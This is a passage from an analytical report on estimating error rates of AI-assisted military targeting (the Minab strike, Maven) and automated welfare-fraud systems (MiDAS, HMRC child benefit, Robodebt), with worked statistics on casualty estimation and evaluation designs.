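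An evaluator who uses such records should publish the total with and without the weak and contested incidents. The evaluator can't calculate a rate of harm per strike from these records, because Airwars does not record strikes that harmed only militants or nobody. A total may also include harm caused by several attackers. In June 2026 Airwars released findings on 1,000 incidents from the war with Iran, but these occurred in 14 countries, including Israel and Saudi Arabia, so they cannot all be US strikes.

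### Estimating the deaths that no list contains

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between lists to estimate how many deaths are missing from all of them. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and count how many in the next catch are marked.

Suppose a hospital list has 600 names, a list of obituaries has 500, and 300 names are on both. The hospital list therefore contains 60 percent of the people in the obituaries. If it contains the same share of all deaths, there were 600 / 0.6 = 1,000. The two lists together have 600 + 500 − 300 = 800 different names, so 200 people are on neither. In general, with lists of *N*₁ and *N*₂ names that share *N*₁₂,

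estimated deaths = *N*₁*N*₂ / *N*₁₂

Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell (2026), in *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates*, give four conditions for estimating a population's size from two lists. The population must not change between lists, every person must have the same chance of appearing on a given list, appearing on one list must not affect the chance of appearing on the other, and names must be matched correctly across the lists.

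The third condition, independence, is the hardest to meet in a war. If families that register a death with a hospital are also more likely to post an obituary, the lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. If families post obituaries mainly because they could not reach a hospital, the lists overlap too little and the estimate is too high.

| Names on both lists | Estimated deaths | Estimated deaths on neither list |
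|---|---|---|
| 400 | 750 | 50 |
| 300 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 200 | 1,500 | 600 |

Sampling error is small by comparison. For an overlap of 300, the 95 percent interval is about 950 to 1,050, but it does not show whether the lists are dependent.

Unequal chances of being listed have a similar effect. Suppose 500 people died in a city, where each list records 80 percent of deaths, and 500 in villages, where each records 20 percent. Each list then has 500 names and they share 340, so the formula gives 735 deaths instead of 1,000. If the evaluator applies the formula to the city and the villages separately, it gives the correct 500 for each. This works only for differences that the lists record, and it still misses people who had no chance of appearing on any list.

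Missed matches raise the estimate, and false matches lower it. For example, if the evaluator misses a tenth of the 300 shared names because of variant spellings, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,111.

A third list makes it possible to allow for dependence between any two. The evaluator can sort the names into seven groups by which lists they are on, and then estimate the deaths on no list as

(*n*₁₂₃ × *n*₁ × *n*₂ × *n*₃) / (*n*₁₂ × *n*₁₃ × *n*₂₃)

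where *n*₁ is the number of names on the first list only, *n*₁₂ the number on the first and second but not the third, and so on. The formula still assumes that there is no further dependence involving all three lists at once, which the data cannot show.

### Three lists from Gaza

Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues (2025), in *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*, applied the method to deaths from injuries between October 7, 2023 and June 30, 2024. Their lists came from hospital records, an online survey by Gaza's health ministry, and obituaries on social media. They averaged several models with different patterns of dependence between the lists and estimated 64,260 deaths, with a 95 percent interval of 55,298 to 78,525.

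The ministry had counted 37,877 deaths by then, 41 percent below the estimate. The estimate is therefore 70 percent higher than the count, but the Lancet's press release, as carried by Scimex's *Deaths from traumatic injury in Gaza ‘exceptionally high’ and under-reported*, wrongly describes it as 41 percent higher.

The ministry produced two of the three lists, so errors in its procedures could affect both. The result also depends heavily on the choice of model, and the intervals from the plausible models together ran from 47,457 to 88,332 deaths. eRaider, a commentator's site, argues that duplicate entries and missed matches inflate the result, and that correcting for a duplicate rate of only 7.5 percent would bring it down to the official figure. The arithmetic holds for a simple two-list estimate of 44,130, because 44,130 × 0.925² is about 37,800. But that is the lowest of three two-list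 estimates, and the other two are 52,034 and 79,686. Their wide spread is a better reason for caution, because it suggests that the lists are not independent.

Dulce Rubio and colleagues reanalyzed the same lists. Jamaluddine's team had filled in missing details, such as a victim's age, before fitting its models, which can introduce bias. Rubio's team instead handled the missing details as part of the estimation, assuming they were missing at random. They estimated 59,441 deaths, with an interval of 50,708 to 68,173. The reanalysis is a useful test of one modeling choice, but it can't correct faults in the lists.

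### A household survey in Gaza

A survey can avoid the ministry's lists by asking randomly chosen households which of their members have died. *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey that interviewers carried out between December 30, 2024 and January 5, 2025. Fighting kept them out of northern Gaza, Gaza City and Rafah, so they interviewed people who had been displaced from those places to the center and south. They visited ten households in each of 200 sampling areas.

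One adult per household first listed everyone who had lived there on October 6, 2023, and then said what had happened to each person. Completing the list before asking about deaths makes it harder to include a cousin who died but lived in another household. The 2,000 households had 9,729 members, of whom 393 had died violently. The team then weighted the answers to match Gaza's population by age, sex, home district and household size.

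The survey's estimate is 75,200 violent deaths, about 3.4 percent of the population, with an interval of 63,600 to 86,800. Because of the clustering and weights, the margin of error is about 45 percent wider than it would be for a simple random sample of the same size. The ministry's count of 49,090 is 35 percent lower than the estimate, close to the 41 percent gap from capture–recapture. This agreement is evidence of an undercount because the survey does not use the ministry's data.

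The survey probably misses some deaths. Nobody could answer for a household without survivors, and the estimate treats about 12,200 missing people as alive. If mortality was higher among people who stayed in areas the interviewers could not reach, the true figure could be 7 to 27 percent higher.

In June 2026 the demographer Sergio DellaPergola and the independent researcher Mark Zlochin challenged the survey in the same journal. AlphaGalileo's *Study Challenges Reliability of Widely Cited Gaza Mortality Survey* summarizes their letter. They found that one team of interviewers had recorded about a quarter of the violent deaths, that sampling areas overlapped, and that families split up by the war might have reported the same death twice.

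Spagat and colleagues had already reported the first problem and explained that this team had worked in heavily attacked areas and in shelters that gave priority to bereaved families. Without the team's interviews, the estimate falls to 64,100.

| Estimate | Period ends | Violent deaths | 95% interval | Ministry's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaluddine and colleagues | June 30, 2024 | 64,260 | 55,298–78,525 | 37,877 |
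| Dulce Rubio and colleagues | June 30, 2024 | 59,441 | 50,708–68,173 | 37,877 |
| Spagat and colleagues | January 5, 2025 | 75,200 | 63,600–86,800 | 49,090 |
| The same, without the team with most deaths | January 5, 2025 | 64,100 | 54,100–74,100 | 49,090 |

The critics go further and drop a second team. They write in The Jewish Chronicle that this cuts the estimate by more than a fifth and brings the ministry's count within the margin of error. Removing teams because they found many deaths would bias any survey downward, but the critics have a better reason to doubt the second team. Its households averaged 2.8 members, 19 percent of them children, compared with 4.9 members and 38 percent in the whole sample. If interviewers left living people off the household lists, the death rate would be too high. Repeat visits to some of those households could have settled the question.

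Spagat replied to an earlier version of the criticism about split families in an article that Jews for Justice for Palestinians republished. The reply was that the chance of selecting both halves of one family among roughly 400,000 households is minuscule. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a family that now lives in two tents has twice the chance of selection. If bereaved families were more likely to split, the survey would include too many of them. Researchers can correct for this by asking how many households the original members now live in and giving each split family a smaller weight.

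### From a count of harm to a system's error rate

Like the military's casualty files, these counts record harm rather than wrong flags. Imagine three armies that each carry out 100 strikes, 20 of which kill civilians:

- The first army hits only correct targets, and 20 strikes also kill bystanders. The precision of its flags is 100 percent.
- The second hits 20 wrong targets, and civilians die in every one. Precision is 80 percent.
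- The third hits 50 wrong targets, but 30 of those buildings are empty. Precision is 50 percent.

A ground sample can begin to separate these cases if investigators record what was at each site, including sites where nobody died. In northern Iraq, Khan and Gopal could find no ISIS target for about half of the roughly 21 deadly strikes. If all of those targets were wrong, at least 10 percent of the 103 strikes hit a wrong target, so precision was at most 90 percent. But some of the targets may have been real and left no trace.

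National death tolls are further from measuring an error rate, for the same reasons as the 83 percent civilian share in Gaza. The household survey also does not separate fighters from civilians. Women, children and people over 64 make up 56 percent of the violent deaths in the survey, so at least 56 percent of those killed were civilians if every fighter was a man between 18 and 64. The Israeli military's database of named militants would have to be complete to narrow the range for how many of the remaining men were civilians.

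To estimate a system's error rate, the evaluator needs the list of strikes that the system nominated, with the time, coordinates and supposed target of each. The army could provide the necessary information without publishing the list. As in Qatar, the evaluator could submit the coordinates of every site in a ground sample, and the army's analysts could report which ones the system had nominated. If the system had nominated 60 of 103 sites and nine of those 60 had no military target, its estimated error rate for completed strikes would be 15 percent, with an interval of about 7 to 27 percent.

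The army could still leave awkward strikes off the list, or lose them, as happened with the Coalition's log. A trusted third party should therefore hold a dated copy before the evaluator reveals which sites are in the sample. The copy should include the nominations officers rejected, because a list of completed strikes contains only the errors they failed to stop.

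## Separating the AI system's errors from those of its data and its users

A list of the targets a system recommended can show that one was wrong, but not why. The system may have misinterpreted accurate data or correctly processed a false record, and an officer may have approved a target that a closer check would have ruled out. These errors need different remedies. The US strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026, shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell them apart.

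### Nine months of reports on Minab

The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard base that had once included its building. Teachers had called parents to collect the children early because bombs were falling on Tehran, and some were still waiting when the missiles hit. Airwars has named 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of the public evidence comes from unnamed officials:

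- March 5: Reuters reported that an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible, as Stewart and Ali (2026) recall in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.
- March 11: People familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the building was on a US target list and that planners may have mistaken it for a military site, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). In another early report, the New York Times expected investigators to blame old targeting data, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*.
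- March 18: Semafor's sources blamed people rather than software, as Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The week before, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress had asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the use of AI in Iran.
- June 24: President Trump said he had seen nothing to make him believe that the missile was American.
- July 13: More than two dozen senators demanded an unclassified account and a plan to prevent a repeat. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was ongoing.
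- July 16: CNN reported that Central Command (CENTCOM) had held the findings of an independent investigation since April, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.
- September: Bloomberg cited people involved in the internal review, who said that the Maven Smart System had recommended the site for attack and that some CENTCOM staff trusted its recommendations too much. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes that report. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).
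- October 13–15: Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a release date. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the findings back until after the midterm elections.
- November 26: The elections were over and the findings were still unpublished, as O'Connor (2026) noted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

After the Kabul strike in 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and give details.

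By early July, nobody had ordered intelligence analysts to review all the available imagery and other evidence on the Minab strike, as they usually do after a notable strike. One of CNN's sources said the review could not take place during the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon feared a repeat of June 2025, when such an assessment contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear program. CENTCOM also let only a few officers see the investigators' interviews, so commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from them.

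### Human error and AI error can both be true

Semafor's sources and Bloomberg's seem to contradict each other. According to Semafor's sources, staff normally select a fixed target such as a base in advance from intelligence and satellite images, CENTCOM keeps it on a list that military lawyers examine, and reviewers look at it again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. They said AI mostly helps to find moving or unknown targets. But they were describing usual practice, and Albergotti says only that the base "likely" reached the list this way. Bloomberg's sources took part in the review of this strike, so they are better placed to know, although they too are anonymous and may want to protect colleagues.

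Both accounts fit the same sequence of events. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noticed changes at the building in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Maven passed on this human error when it recommended the site, whose record still described a Guard facility, and officers accepted the recommendation without catching the error.

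Albergotti's conclusion in March that the speculation about AI "turned out to be wrong" was therefore premature. Albergotti also argues that AI was unlikely to make this mistake because an internet search would have found the school. That may be true of a system that searches the internet for every target, but if Bloomberg's sources are right, the system in use recommended the school anyway. Palantir's statement is also weaker than it sounds, because the Pentagon has not released the evidence.

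People who blame AI have had no better evidence. In April, *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, tied the school bombing to Maven's recommendations. An AI system wrote the entry's summary from news coverage. Blaming "AI" also doesn't identify which part of Maven needs fixing. Defense One (2026) points out that Anthropic's Claude, which many early reports blamed, is only one part of Maven. Other parts detect objects in images or rank targets.

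### No way of knowing

The US military could not say whether AI had any role in an earlier strike that it had already investigated. On the night of February 2, 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and the Pentagon later accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few meters from a parked car when it was hit.

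In the month of the strikes, CENTCOM's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that computer vision had helped to identify the targets. Two years later, a spokesperson told Airwars that a comprehensive investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson added that CENTCOM had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described.

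The second statement undermines the first, because finding no indication of AI is informative only if the investigators looked for it. Airwars, which has read hundreds of US casualty assessments, says those assessments have not examined the technology used to choose the target. But Airwars can't show that AI was involved in this strike either. Moore was speaking about the whole operation, and algorithms may have found some of the targets while analysts found the rest.

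The military already has part of the solution. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Project Maven, puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products. If that notice and an identification number for the output stayed in the target file until the strike, CENTCOM could look up whether analysts used AI in al-Rawi's case. The file also needs an entry when analysts find a target without AI. Otherwise, a missing notice could mean that they used no AI or that the record was lost.

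### Five parts of an error

A wrong strike can have at least five contributing causes, so knowing that an AI system was used in it is not enough to explain the error. Each cause leaves its own kind of record.

| Part of the error | What the reports suggest about Minab | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Stale input | The database still listed a Guard facility | A copy of each input as the system received it, with its source and the date somebody last verified it |
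| Wrong inference | Unknown; the system may have had newer images and missed the change | The system's version, output and confidence, and the evidence it used |
| Ranking | Maven recommended the site for the first day | The full ranked list, with scores, after each update |
| Human check too short or absent | Some staff trusted Maven too much, and it is unclear whether an optional check of the intelligence took place | The files reviewers opened, their edits and rejections, and the time they spent |
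| Speed and volume | US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours | The number of targets waiting and reviewers on duty, hour by hour |

With these records, an evaluator can replay a case and change one thing at a time. If correcting the database entry stops the system from recommending the site, the error depended on the old entry. The evaluator can also add newer images or vary how much time reviewers have, as in a seeded test. Minab is now well known in the field, so a test of reviewers needs a similar but less famous site.

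Several causes can each be necessary for the same error. Suppose an evaluator replays 100 wrong recommendations and finds that up-to-date records would have prevented 60 of them and careful human review would have prevented 50. These figures add up to more than 100 because they count twice the 30 errors that either remedy alone would have prevented. Using both remedies would have prevented 80. An official finding that outdated data caused a strike therefore doesn't rule out the software or the reviewers as causes too.

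The evaluator also has to look at correct recommendations before attributing errors to hasty review. If reviewers spent less than a minute on 90 percent of the wrong targets and on 90 percent of the correct ones, the comparison gives no evidence that haste mattered. Only a test that varies the review time can show whether it did.

System and user errors also overlap in older cases. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) attributes this mainly to the crew's deference to the ship's combat system, which had marked the airliner with a fighter jet's icon. O'Connor writes that investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. The wrong icon would be an inference error, and the crew's acceptance of it would be a failed check, so fixing either might have saved the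 plane.

Speed is the hardest part to judge from published figures. Airwars cites a former head of the geospatial agency, who said that Maven can make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour and that a team of 20 people using it had outperformed the 2,000-strong targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion. If 20 people had to review 1,000 targets in one hour, they could spend 72 seconds on each. If the same targets arrived evenly over 24 hours and 20 people were always on duty, they could spend about 29 minutes on each. The daily total is the same in both cases, so only an hourly record can distinguish them. More time would not have helped at Minab if reviewers had used it only to reread the same database entry.

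The published figures may measure different things. The Decoder reports that the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, while CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that it helped US forces strike more than 1,000. If both numbers were exact and referred to the same sites, reviewers would have rejected almost nothing. A log of nominations, rejections and strikes would show the rejection rate.

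### Errors with the system and without it

Finding the causes of one strike doesn't show whether an army should use the system. The Minab strike could have happened without Maven, because the false entry was years old. But analysts working by hand might have avoided it, either because they reached fewer sites on the first day or because they noticed the school's separate entrance. If using Maven kept officers from striking some other school, no journalist would know to report it. The decision depends on how many errors the army makes with the system, over many cases, compared with how many it would make without it.

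Larry Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser who warned that misidentifications were undercounted, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides. Without such checks, Lewis said, a military can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

Human analysts also make many mistakes without AI. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. This is a share of harmful incidents, so it doesn't give the error rate per strike. Air Force Times cites Pentagon accuracy figures for Maven and for human analysts working separately. But the army needs to know how well analysts perform when they use Maven. Together they could do better than either alone, or worse than analysts alone if the analysts defer to Maven.

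Comparing the war on Iran with an earlier one would not isolate the system's effect either, because the enemy, the rules and the quality of the intelligence were different, and the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff in the meantime. Isolating that effect requires a planned test.

| Design | How it works | What it needs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired review | Two analysts judge the same file, one with the system's output and one without | Random assignment, separate verdicts, and a reference check when they disagree | Errors that both analysts make, and the system's effect on which files exist |
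| Silent running | The system processes live data, but nobody who selects targets sees its output | A full human team, a locked copy of the output, and reference checks of targets on only one list | How people behave when they see the output |
| Staggered rollout | Units get the system at different times, in an order drawn by lot | Several units, the same error checks in each, and counts of strikes as well as errors | Small effects, unless there are many units |

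Suppose pairs of analysts judge 1,000 files. Both are wrong about 30 of them, only the analyst without the system is wrong about 40, and only the analyst with it is wrong about 20. The error rates are 7 percent without the system and 5 percent with it. If *b* and *c* are the two kinds of disagreement (40 and 20) and *n* is the number of files, the standard error of the difference is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

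or 0.8 percentage points. The system therefore reduces the error rate by between about 0.5 and 3.5 points. With two separate sets of 1,000 files, the margin of error would be 2.1 points, and the difference could be due to chance.

Paired review also takes little work because, as in the comparison of two fraud systems, the evaluator has to check only the 60 disputed files. However, this misses the 30 shared errors, and a mistake about a site like the Minab school could be one of them.

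Silent running also tests how the system finds targets. Suppose analysts nominate 100 targets and the system nominates 1,000, with 80 on both lists. The evaluator checks all 20 that only the analysts nominated and a random sample of 200 from the 920 that only the system nominated. If 30 of those 200 are wrong, then about 138 of the 920 are wrong, give or take about 40. Commanders may refuse to leave promising targets alone during a war, but CENTCOM builds its lists of fixed targets years in advance, so it could run this test in peacetime.

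A staggered rollout measures the combined effect of the software, its users and the faster pace. Suppose the share of wrong targets falls from 8 to 5 percent in the units that get the system first, and from 8 to 7 percent in those still waiting. The waiting units improved by one percentage point without the system, so its estimated effect is two points instead of three.

The number of units limits how much a staggered rollout can prove. There are 70 ways to choose four of eight units to go first, so if the order is random and the system has no effect, the most favorable split would still occur by chance one time in 70. With two of four units there are only six ways, so even the clearest result would occur by chance one time in six. Airwars reports that Maven is already available to every US service and combatant command, so a staggered rollout would now have to test a new version or feature.

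### Fewer errors per strike, more errors in total

A system can lower the error rate and still cause more errors if it increases the number of strikes. CSIS describes the first day's 1,000 targets as ten times what was possible before Maven. Suppose an army without a system strikes 100 targets a day and 5 percent are wrong, which is five wrong targets a day. If it strikes 1,000 a day with the system and 2 percent are wrong, it strikes 20 wrong targets a day. The error rate would have to fall below 0.5 percent for the daily number of errors to fall.

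This comparison makes the system look worse than it is if the army would eventually strike the same targets anyway. If the army would hit 13,000 sites with or without the system, the system shortens the campaign from 130 days to 13 and reduces the number of wrong targets from 650 to 260. An evaluator therefore has to count strikes over the whole campaign to find out whether the system adds strikes or only brings them forward.

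The reports from Iran suggest that it may do both. Steven Feldstein, a former US official at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible. By July, CENTCOM's commander had reportedly warned Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet the conflict continued into November. An army that wants more targets may then have to accept weaker evidence, as Israeli officers said theirs did with Lavender. If it does, its earlier error rate would underestimate the errors in the next strikes.

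## Learning from appeals, complaints and mass re-reviews of fraud flags

People wrongly accused of benefit fraud can appeal or complain, which reveals some of a system's errors to welfare agencies. Armies rarely have such evidence. In rare cases, an agency re-reviews nearly every fraud flag.

### What a 75 percent success rate shows

Suppose an agency penalizes 10,000 people for fraud, 800 of them appeal, and 600 win. The 75 percent success rate describes only the 800 appeals. If the judges were always right, 600 of those penalties were wrong and 200 were right, but nobody has checked the other 9,200. The share of all penalties that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 6 percent (600 of 10,000) to 98 percent (9,800 of 10,000).

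The true rate depends on who appeals. The odds that an appeal succeeds are 600 to 200, or 3, so

odds that a penalty is wrong = 3 × (share of rightly penalized people who appeal) / (share of wrongly penalized people who appeal)

If 30 percent of the wrongly penalized and 2.5 percent of the rightly penalized appeal, the odds that a penalty was wrong are 0.25, and the error rate is 20 percent. If 6.7 percent of the wrongly penalized and 20 percent of the rightly penalized appeal, the odds are 9 and the error rate is 90 percent. Both cases produce 800 appeals and 600 wins.

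| What affects appeals | How it works | Success rate compared with the true error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of one's own case | People who know they lied expect to lose and don't appeal | Too high |
| Money and legal help | Lawyers with little time take the strongest cases | Too high |
| Size of the penalty | People don't fight over small sums | Too low if small penalties are wrong more often, otherwise too high |
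| Missed notices and deadlines | People who never saw the agency's questions also miss the penalty notice | Too low if the agency treats silence as fraud |
| Fear of prosecution or deportation | People pay to avoid attention | Too low if it mostly deters the innocent, too high if it mostly deters the guilty |
| Early settlement | The agency gives up its weakest cases before a hearing | Too low if settlements don't count as wins |

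The number of successful appeals is safer to use than the success rate, because it gives a minimum number of wrong flags regardless of why people appealed. But a judge may cancel a penalty because the agency missed its own deadline, so the evaluator should count only appeals won on the accusation itself.

### How MiDAS turned silence into fraud

In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency replaced its 30-year-old computer system with a $47 million one called MiDAS. It also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators, as Gilman recounts. MiDAS searched up to six years of records for claims that did not match other data, and then followed fixed rules:

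1. It spread a claimant's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks and then lost the job appeared to earn $500 in each of 13 weeks, so an honest report of no earnings in week ten looked like a lie.
2. It posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. The agency sent no letter or email about it, and many of these people had stopped claiming and had no reason to log in.
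3. If the claimant didn't reply, or answered yes to one of the questions, MiDAS recorded fraud.
4. It stopped any benefits, added penalties and sent a demand for payment that did not give the facts behind the finding.

The claimant then had 30 days to appeal, but the agency left more than 90 percent of helpline calls unanswered. It accused more than 40,000 people of fraud between October 2013 and August 2015.

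By 2014, judges hearing appeals had seen enough cases to alert the agency, and one called its evidence "laughable". Its managers responded by complaining about critical judges. The agency labelled each case as fraud without examining whether the person had meant to deceive, in effect claiming perfect accuracy about intent. It stopped the automatic findings in August 2015, after a federal lawsuit, pressure from the US government and heavy press coverage. According to Government Technology, officials refused to explain the false accusations even after the first review, though judges' decisions and internal records pointed to faulty data.

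### What the 93 percent counts

The best-known figure about MiDAS is that reviewers found no fraud in 93 percent of the flagged cases they examined. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases, and that the agency and the US Department of Labor reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965. Associated Press (2017) adds that the computer alone had handled these cases. Accounts differ on who produced the figure. Gilman's article attributes it to an audit by the agency, but a federal court ruling quoted in the article credits Michigan's auditor general.

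The 93 percent is therefore the share of reviewed, computer-only findings that the agency reversed. But *How algorithms intended to root out welfare fraud often punish the poor* (Gilman, 2020) applies it to all of the roughly 48,000 accusations. The figure also isn't a false positive rate, although the court described the reversed findings as false positives.

When the first results came out, US Representative Sander Levin called for a review of all the automated cases (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). The agency agreed and published the outcome in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

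| Fraud findings | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first review | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer alone, all re-reviewed cases | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All re-reviewed cases | 62,784 | 70% |
| Settled on appeal, not re-reviewed | 4,955 | Not stated |

If the cases in the first review are all among the 40,195, the agency reversed about 74 percent of the remaining computer-only cases. In that case, the first batch was worse than the rest, and 93 percent was too high an estimate even for computer-only findings. The lower rate for investigators' cases doesn't prove that they halved the errors, because the agency may have sent them different kinds of cases. But 44 percent is a very high error rate for findings that a person had examined.

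The agency re-reviewed only findings that had not been appealed. The error rate for all 67,739 findings is 65 percent if none of the 4,955 appealed findings were wrong and 72 percent if all of them were. Appeals alone would have left a much wider range. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed 41 percent of the agency's decisions in appeals of all kinds. If claimants won the same share of the 4,955 fraud appeals, the error rate could have been anywhere from 3 to 96 percent. The 41 percent would also have been too low as an estimate of the error rate, as one would expect when the system treated a failure to respond as fraud.

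The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The fraud flags were therefore also wrong about the overpayment in fewer than half of the 43,928 reversed cases, or less than 35 percent of all re-reviewed cases. For the penalties, which required intent, the relevant error rate is 70 percent.

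WCMU's *State unemployment fraud review vindicates over 44-thousand* (2017) reported that the agency had falsely accused 44,000 people, but that figure was the number of cases. The review covered 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people, according to MIRS News Service. The agency upheld 18,856 cases, so at most that many people had no finding reversed. Between about 31,000 and 44,000 people therefore had at least one false finding. Some waited almost four years for the correction, and lawsuits over repayment lasted more than a decade.

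### Child benefit and airline records in Britain

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally have to live in the UK. To find claimants who had moved abroad, it asked the Home Office to match claimants with airline passenger records. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains that these records can include people who booked a flight and never took it. The records also left out returns by ferry or rail, or across the Irish land border.

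In a 2024 pilot, HMRC excluded people whose payroll records showed they still worked in the UK. It found 61 percent of the remaining 3,656 claimants ineligible. When it expanded the checks in August 2025, it dropped the payroll step because the temporary staff lacked the experience to do it. The data match also covered five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC noticed only later. By the end of October, it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants before asking them for an explanation.

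On November 6, HMRC said it was confident that most of its child benefit suspensions were correct, according to Revenuebenefits' *HMRC* (2025). In an internal document, HMRC predicted that 64 percent of the suspended claimants would prove ineligible, The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports. By July 27, 2026, HMRC had instead found about 14,400 claimants eligible and 9,300 ineligible, with 100 cases still open, according to the latest count, in a letter to Parliament from its chief executive, Marks (2026). About 61 percent of the suspensions had therefore affected eligible families.

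The letter also shows how misleading the closed cases were while others were still open. The last column gives bounds on the ineligible share of all 23,800 cases, assuming HMRC's decisions so far were right.

| Date | Eligible | Ineligible | Open | Ineligible share of closed cases | Bounds for all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 | 19% | 3–90% |
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8% | 4–46% |
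| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 5,700 | 27% | 21–45% |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 41% | 40–42% |
| July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 39% | 39% |

Eligible people usually answered quickly, so the cases closed by December made the checks look worse than they were. The July result falls outside February's bounds because, between those months, HMRC reversed some decisions after claimants asked it to reconsider.

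HMRC announced different figures at the time. It acknowledged more than 3,600 reinstatements in November and reported 17,000 in January, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) explains that HMRC later found it had wrongly included cases it had screened but never opened. National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives another official figure, "over 8000" eligible claimants, which evidently leaves out the 5,327 people whom HMRC cleared through payroll records.

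The final count contains errors in both directions. HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, which may have cleared some who had left the country. It also ended payments to people who did not reply. In January, Marks said claimants in 5,600 open cases had not responded and that HMRC deemed them to have left. By February, the number of claimants found ineligible had risen by 4,600. If all 4,600 findings were based only on a failure to reply, and an evaluator counts them as unresolved, the share of eligible families is between 61 and 80 percent. The true share is probably near the lower end, since people who have emigrated are unlikely to answer a letter sent to their old address.

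### Why few complaints meant little

HMRC pointed out that complaints had stayed low, but it tracked them for all its child benefit checks together, which made an increase caused by the travel data harder to see. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about one in 280 of the eligible claimants whose payments it had suspended. That low rate mainly shows how few people pursue a claim once their payments resume.

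Phone calls were a better warning. HMRC handled one call a week for every 23 open enquiries in mid-September 2025, and one for every eight by early October. A call doesn't prove that a flag was wrong, but a sudden rise in the rate is a good reason to check a random sample immediately.

Press reports and questions from Parliament's Treasury Committee added to the pressure on HMRC, which changed the process within two to four weeks of the problems emerging. It had completed 76 percent of the eligible claimants' cases by mid-November and 93 percent by the end of December. People suspended in August could have waited months, but HMRC could not calculate the average wait.

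The first reports concerned families in Northern Ireland who had flown out of the UK and returned through Ireland. HMRC eventually found 744 of 826 claimants there (90 percent) eligible. Excluding Northern Ireland, the share would still be about 59 percent. The complaints had exposed a real fault, but it accounted for only a small part of the errors.

HMRC has since restored the payroll check and now asks for evidence before it suspends payments. By July 2026 it had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, and it found the claimant ineligible in nearly half of the closed cases. Marks compares this favorably with the earlier 39 percent, but most of the enquiries were still open, so the final share found ineligible could be anywhere from about 8 to 92 percent.

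### Robodebt and errors of law

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, averaged income much as MiDAS did. The welfare department spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over fortnights and demanded repayment if the result didn't match what the person had reported. The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

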